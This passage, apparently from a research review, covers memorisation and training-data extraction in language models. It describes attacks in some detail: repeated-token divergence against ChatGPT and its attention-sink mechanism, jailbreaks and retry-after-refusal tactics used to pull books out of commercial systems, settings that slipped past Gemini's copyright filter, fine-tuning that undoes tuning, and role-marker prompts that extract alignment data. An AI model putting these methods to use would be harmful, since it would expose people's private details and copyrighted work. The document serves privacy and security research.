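The 26 most repeated documents account for about 59 percent of Comma's successful attempts. With so few documents, the 48.5 percent rate is imprecise. If we treat each document as a single trial, the true rate could plausibly be between about 30 and 68 percent. Even the low end is far above OLMo 3's 2.8 percent, so chance doesn't explain the difference between the models. Model size doesn't explain it either, since OLMo 3 is larger and should memorise more.

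Barmina and colleagues don't explain the difference, but part of it may arise because the counts record how often a passage occurs in the data, not how often the model processed it. Comma was trained on 2 trillion tokens from a collection of about 464 billion, so it went through the collection a little over four times on average. It would have processed a passage with one occurrence about four times, and a passage with ten occurrences about 43 times.

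OLMo 3's training data contain about 6 trillion tokens. If the model went through them roughly once, the fairest comparison is between its documents that occur two to nine times and Comma's documents that occur once. The success rate for both groups is 0.9 percent. The equal rates may be a coincidence, because the models and their data differ in many other ways, and Comma's developers may have repeated some sources more than others.

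On the same assumption, ten occurrences meant about 13 times as many exposures per trillion training tokens for Comma as for OLMo 3, a difference that the Hubble results suggest would matter. The top group also has no upper limit, so Comma's 26 documents might include licences with thousands of copies, while many of OLMo 3's 211 might have only a few dozen. Researchers could check this by comparing documents that each model had processed the same number of times.

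### What models recite when nobody is attacking them

Targeted extraction tells us what an attacker who already has the start of a document can get. Barmina and colleagues also measured how often the models recite training text when the prompt isn't designed to make them do so. They tried everyday sentences, sentences from sources related to the training data, a single common word and no prompt at all. They removed any sentence that occurred in the training data. These are the percentages of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from anywhere in the training data:

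| Prompt | Comma | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Sentence from a related source | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| One common word | 10.9 | 8.6 |
| Nothing | 17.7 | 41.4 |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 13.6 | 9.0 |

OLMo 3 and Comma rarely recited long passages when prompted with ordinary sentences. Both recited more often with no prompt than under attack. Most of the longest matches were boilerplate. In a sample of 100 OLMo 3 outputs, 72 were coding exercises or other code, and about half of Comma's were licences.

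We would expect this from pretraining. A base model without a prompt produces the kinds of document it was trained on, so if a licence makes up one in a hundred of those documents, a well-trained model should write it about one time in a hundred. The model is much less likely to write a licence after a sentence from a conversation.

Duplicate text in the training data doesn't account for all memorisation. In 6.6 percent of Comma's outputs without a prompt, and 5.1 percent of those under attack, the first 50 tokens of the longest match occurred only once in the training data. But Comma had probably processed much of this text several times, so these matches aren't clear cases of memorisation from a single exposure.

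The attack results also show that a targeted test can miss much of what a model recites. Comma gave the true continuation of the document in only 2.2 percent of attempts, but 13.6 percent of its outputs contained a long passage from some document. The first figure is more relevant to concerns about one particular document, and the second to concerns about any recitation at all.

None of these prompts came from real users, and both models are base models. For chat models, Barmina and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Aerni and colleagues, in which up to 15 percent of the output in response to harmless requests overlapped with a snapshot of the web. Aerni and colleagues counted matches of 50 characters, which are often short enough to be stock phrases, so their figure isn't comparable with those in the table.

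### Which cause explains what

Storing text doesn't require left-to-right prediction, since diffusion models benefit as much from storing it and can also recite it. But left-to-right training seems to make stored text easier to extract. Someone with the start of a passage can more often get a long exact continuation, because every copy of the passage trained the model to continue it from that start.

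Repetition largely determines which passages a model stores and how firmly. It is also the easiest factor for developers to change, since they can remove duplicates while keeping a training objective that works well. But the objective is also a cause, because extra copies matter only when training rewards the model for predicting them.

None of these studies makes a matched comparison that varies both the training objective and the number of copies. Von Arx and Dieudonné varied the number of copies, but both of their models predicted the next token. Luo and colleagues used a very different objective, but didn't vary the number of copies. The Hubble models were trained with a carefully controlled number of copies, but with only one objective.

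Researchers could combine these designs by pretraining a diffusion model and a left-to-right model of the same size on the Hubble data, and checking that the two are equally capable on ordinary tests. For each model they would calculate

storage(k) = average loss on inserted passages with 0 copies − average loss on inserted passages with k copies.

The two losses aren't quite the same quantity, because a diffusion model's loss is an upper bound on a text's negative log probability. Researchers should therefore compare how quickly storage rises with k in each model, rather than the total amount stored. They should also test recitation with the missing text at the end of a passage, in the middle and scattered throughout, so that the test doesn't favour the task either model was trained on.

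If storage rises equally quickly in both models but the diffusion model recites less when given only an opening, left-to-right training mainly makes stored text easier to get out. If storage rises more slowly in the diffusion model and that model recites less in every test, the left-to-right objective probably causes some of the storage as well.

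## Does post-training remove memorised text or hide it?

Most tests of memorisation use base models, but most people use tuned ones, which seldom recite long passages. Post-training may have erased the memorised text, or the text may still be in the weights and the model has only learned not to write it out. In the second case, anything that undoes the tuning could bring the text back.

### Why a tuned model can look clean

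Researchers can test a base model for memorised text by giving it the start of a passage, but a chat model usually replies instead of continuing the passage. Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the start of a passage about the BBC's staff numbers and asked it to continue. It replied that they hadn't provided complete information, although it had memorised the passage. Developers also train some models to refuse requests to recite text.

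Both effects lower the first factor in

P(recitation) = P(the model starts to continue the passage) × P(it gets the rest right once it has started).

Suppose a model that starts reciting a passage has a 0.61 chance of finishing it, as it does when each of the 50 remaining tokens has a probability of 0.99. If post-training lowers the chance of starting from 1 to 0.001, the model will recite the whole passage about once in 1,600 attempts. A short test would probably find nothing, even though the model still stores the passage. Refusals that depend on the first few tokens of an answer can hide harmful abilities in the same way.

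### What came out of ChatGPT in 2023

Nasr and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. When they asked it to continue random snippets, only 0.02 percent of the tokens it produced were part of a 50-token sequence copied from public text. The figure was 0.85 percent for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions but not to chat.

The team then found an input that made the chat model drop the conversation and write like a base model. It produced training text about 150 times as often as before. With $200 of queries, the team collected over 10,000 different passages, the longest more than 4,000 characters. According to *Extracting training data from ChatGPT*, the team's post about the work, direct copies of training text made up over 5 percent of the output in the strongest version of the attack. Of the 15,000 outputs the team checked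 for personal information, 16.9 percent contained memorised details such as email addresses and phone numbers.

OpenAI hadn't published its training data, so the researchers combined four large public datasets into nine terabytes of text and searched it for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They had already checked news articles too recent to be in such datasets and found no overlaps longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations, so coincidental matches of 50 tokens are very unlikely. But the check missed many memorised outputs. In a sample of 494 outputs, it identified 70, while a manual web search found 150.

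The best evidence that tuning hides text comes from a follow-up test in which Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from the chat model and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. The model completed only 3.5 percent of them correctly, although it had already produced them all under attack. The instruct model completed 75 percent. Since two differently tuned models had memorised the same passages, the text almost certainly came from pretraining.

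This test can't show that post-training erased nothing, though. The researchers chose passages that the chat model had produced, so the sample couldn't include any passage that tuning had erased. A fairer test would start with passages that the base model can recite, but OpenAI hadn't released the base model. Under attack, the chat model produced new memorised passages at about the same rate as the instruct model, which is some indirect evidence that tuning erased little. Nasr and colleagues also point out that models can take several passes through new data to forget memorised text, and that post-training is usually far shorter than pretraining.

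The researchers told OpenAI about the attack in August 2023 and published it 90 days later. When the news site 404 Media tried it for *Google researchers attack convinces ChatGPT to reveal its training data*, ChatGPT refused. Security Affairs' *Researchers devised an attack technique to extract ChatGPT training data* reports the researchers' complaint that OpenAI had blocked this one exploit without fixing the underlying vulnerability.

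### How repetition resets a model

The attack relied on making the model repeat a single token many times. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect to how models recognise the start of a text.

Attention weights have to sum to one, even when no token is useful to a layer. Models learn to put the spare weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In Llama 2, the first attention layer marks the first token, and a single neuron in a later layer responds to the mark by making that token's vector very large. Later layers then put a lot of attention weight on that token.

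The first layer can recognise the first token because that token has nothing before it to attend to, so its update is just its own value vector. Now suppose a text has k ordinary tokens followed by n copies of a token x. At the last copy, the update is

update = w × (average value vector of the ordinary tokens) + (1 − w) × v(x),

where w is the total weight on the ordinary tokens and v(x) is the value vector of x. If all the attention scores are equal, w = k/(k + n). With 20 ordinary tokens and 500 copies, w is only about 4 percent, so the update is almost the same as if x stood alone at the start of a text. Position information doesn't prevent this, since in nearly all current models it affects the queries and keys but not the values. Yona and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the last copy's final vector approaches the one it would have alone.

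The layer therefore marks the repeated tokens as first tokens too. When the researchers switched off the neurons that do this, the vectors of both the first token and the repeated ones shrank. They found similar patterns in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral.

This helps explain how a chat model can stop following a conversation. If it treats its position as the start of a new document, the context that normally makes it answer as an assistant has little effect. Base models recite memorised text especially often when their context is empty, so a chat model in this state might recite more too.

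This explanation is incomplete, however. Yona and colleagues studied open models, not ChatGPT, and Nasr and colleagues found that one open model, LLaMA 7B, also stopped repeating the token but didn't then produce training data. The fault can make a model stop repeating the token, but what it writes next depends on what text it has memorised and how likely it is to reproduce it.

Blocking repeated words isn't a complete fix either, because runs of similar but different tokens can trigger the same fault. Yona and colleagues developed a correction to the model's internals that they say stops both versions without harming general performance. It would still block only one way of extracting the memorised text.

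### Whole books from commercial systems

In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover 13 books from four commercial systems (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Eleven of the books were still in copyright in the United States. Most were books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised heavily, so they aren't typical of books in general. The researchers gave each system the short opening of a book, usually the first sentence or two, and no other text from it.

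To score the results, software found the stretches where the output matched the book exactly. It joined stretches separated by at most two words and discarded any result under 20 words. Then it joined the remaining stretches across gaps of up to ten words and discarded anything under 100. The score was

recall = words in the remaining stretches / words in the book.

Words in the gaps didn't count, and repeated output counted only once. Common phrases therefore couldn't raise the score, while passages that came out in the wrong order could be missed. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

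| System | Recall | Longest passage (words) | Cost of continuing the book | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 | Yes |

Claude also produced over 94 percent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most experiments with books in copyright recovered 10 percent or less. None of the experiments recovered the romance novel *The Duchess War* or a control novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the models to have been trained on it.

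GPT-4.1 scored low partly because of its refusals. It recited about 3,200 words of *Harry Potter* and refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. When Ahmed and colleagues started each chapter separately and retried after refusals, they recovered more text from the books they tested. GPT-4.1 had therefore memorised more than the first test showed.

The table can't be used to rank the four models by how much they memorised, because the researchers adjusted the settings for each system, used jailbreaks on only two and mostly report the best single run. A different method might have extracted much more from GPT-4.1 or any of the others.

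Ahmed and colleagues reported their findings to the companies on 9 September 2025. They mention acknowledgements from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but no reply from xAI, which makes Grok. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its own app, though the researchers don't link this to their findings. When the 90-day waiting period ended in December, the method still worked on some systems.

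### Further training can bring text back

If fine-tuning makes a model recite a book, and neither the fine-tuning data nor the prompt contained the words, the book must already have been in the model's weights. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, describe two attacks that undo a model's tuning and recover thousands of training examples. In one, they fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service, and it then reproduced pieces of *New York Times* articles.

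*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) makes the much larger claim that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a book. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on an author's books, then tested them on a book they had left out. Given a plot summary of a passage from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *Between the World and Me*, the ordinary GPT-4o wrote text that fitted the plot but didn't copy the book, while the fine-tuned version reproduced substantial excerpts word for word.

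Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts that fine-tuning can reveal memorised text but disputes that percentage. Cooper, who worked on the ChatGPT and commercial book studies, points out that it includes any match of five or more consecutive words, whereas a claim of extraction usually requires at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The researchers generated 100 outputs for every excerpt, about 100 times the length of the book in total, and counted a word as covered if it was part of a match in any output. This gives short phrases many chances to match by coincidence.

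The prompts also contained a detailed summary of each excerpt, including names, events and some of the wording. The researchers excluded matches that copied five or more consecutive words from the prompt, but a model could still rebuild a phrase from words scattered through the summary. For example, if a summary mentions two hobbits, their names and a walk down to a marsh, a capable model might write the book's sentence without having memorised it.

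The study's own results give some reason for doubt. For 24 of its 243 pairs of book and model, it reports coverage of 20 to 51 percent even though no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words. GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3 to 19.4 percent after fine-tuning on synthetic stories, while its longest matching passage stayed at 18 words. We can't tell how much of that increase is coincidence, because the original model had probably been trained on the novel. Cooper recommends running the same test on books published after the model's training data ended, because any coverage of those books would be a false positive.

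The longest passages are much better evidence. The study's longest exact match was about 460 words, far too long to be a coincidence or a reconstruction from a summary. So fine-tuning seems to bring back some hidden text, but it's unclear how much of a typical book it recovers.

Cooper also warns that neither memorisation nor extraction alone shows market substitution, which in copyright disputes means that someone could use the output instead of buying the original. Scattered five-word fragments wouldn't replace a book, even if the model had memorised them all, and someone would need the book itself to put them in order. Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o text alone cost at least $11,500, or about $140 for each of the 81 books. The nearly complete copies that Ahmed and colleagues recovered are closer to substitutes, though extracting *Harry Potter* cost $120, more than buying it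 in a shop.

### Telling removal from hiding

Failing to extract memorised text doesn't prove that the model has lost it. For example, after Lin and colleagues gave their poisoned model ordinary coding training, it stopped producing the planted key, but it might still have assigned that key a higher probability than a model never trained on the key would.

Showing removal requires a comparison with a second model that had the same training and tuning, except that its developers left the passage out. Researchers could then calculate

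trace = log₂ P(passage | first model) − log₂ P(passage | second model),

using the same prompt for both. A trace near zero means that the first model finds the passage no easier to predict than a model that never had it.

They would then need to fine-tune both models on the same unrelated text and measure the trace again. Suppose the passage is Dana's ten-digit phone number, which takes 33.2 bits to guess, and the unrelated text is other people's emails. If both tuned models need about 33 bits, the trace is zero and the number seems to be gone. If the first needs only 5 bits while the second still needs 33, the trace has risen to 28 bits. The emails didn't contain Dana's number, so the first model must have kept it all along.

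If the trace stayed near zero under many prompts and several kinds of further training, that would be good evidence of removal, but not proof, because some untried method might still recover the number. Developers could be certain only if they retrained the model from scratch without the number.

The Hubble models would suit this test, since some were trained with planted passages and others without. Commercial models are harder to test because outsiders don't have a matching model trained without the passage and often can't see the probabilities.

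### Post-training adds memorised text of its own

Models can also memorise post-training examples. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, reasoned that because role markers appear only in post-training, a model given just the marker for a user's message might produce the kind of message that followed it in training. They tested this on OLMo 2 13B, whose 939,000 instruction-tuning examples are public.

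They compared 100,000 of the model's outputs with these examples letter by letter and found almost no close matches. They then used an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector that represents its meaning, and counted an output as memorised if its similarity to a training example was at least 0.95. They found at least ten times as many matches this way. In one case, the model reproduced a multiple-choice maths question with the same correct answer but different wrong ones. The similarity was 0.986 in meaning but only 0.699 in spelling.

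This is a looser standard than memorisation of a particular passage. Many maths questions share a template, and a model that had learned the template could produce a close match to a question that was not in its training data. Testing the model on similar questions left out of training, as Cooper and colleagues recommend for web text, would show how many of the matches depend on memory.

Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning to solve maths problems, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. The probability of some questions rose about a millionfold, from about 10^−11 in the base model to 10^−5 after training. This is surprising because reinforcement learning rewards the model for its answers, not for writing the questions, and Barbero and colleagues don't know why it happened. The model may have become more likely to write maths questions of any kind,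 which could explain part of the increase but wouldn't easily explain an exact copy of a long, arbitrary question.

Barbero and colleagues also collected about 930,000 examples from the larger model and used them to tune OLMo 2 7B. The tuned model did about as well on most tests as a version tuned on the original data, but it scored 50 percent rather than 66 percent on following precise instructions. A competitor could therefore copy much of the value of a company's tuning data without getting the exact examples. The attack works only if users control the role markers, which most commercial services don't allow.

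Post-training can therefore make a model less likely to recite web pages while exposing it to new text that it might reveal. For a company that tunes a model on its customers' messages, leaking the new text may be the more serious problem.

### Are refusals and output filters enough?

Hidden text arguably does no harm if it stays hidden. Ordinary prompts seldom produce long recitations, and someone who wants to read a novel has easier ways to get it. Companies can also add refusals and filters that compare the output with protected text. OpenAI stopped the published attack on ChatGPT, and GPT-4.1's refusals limited the main book experiment to first chapters.

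For popular books, this is a fairly strong argument. A publisher can supply the exact text to block, and a rare leak of a few pages probably won't reduce sales much. But the filters that companies used in 2025 were unreliable. Gemini's service sometimes stopped returning text and cited its rules on reciting copyrighted material, but the researchers found settings that avoided this and recovered most of *Harry Potter*. Barbero and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that exact-match filters miss text with small changes in style.

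Private information is harder to protect. Dana's phone number is only ten digits long, so a filter that looks for 50-token matches would miss it. Nobody has a complete list of the private details in a web-sized dataset. A filter could block everything that looks like a phone number, but then Maria's assistant couldn't read Maria the number in Dana's latest email. A single leak may harm Dana, even if leaks are rare.

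Filters also protect only the service that runs them. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filter or fine-tune away its refusals. Developers of those models have to deal with memorised text before release, for instance by removing repeated documents from the pretraining data.

In copyright law, storing text may matter even if the model never outputs it. Ahmed and colleagues cite a German ruling against OpenAI, under appeal when they published, that text memorised in a model's weights can itself be an infringing copy. If that ruling stands, even a perfect output filter wouldn't rule out infringement in Germany.
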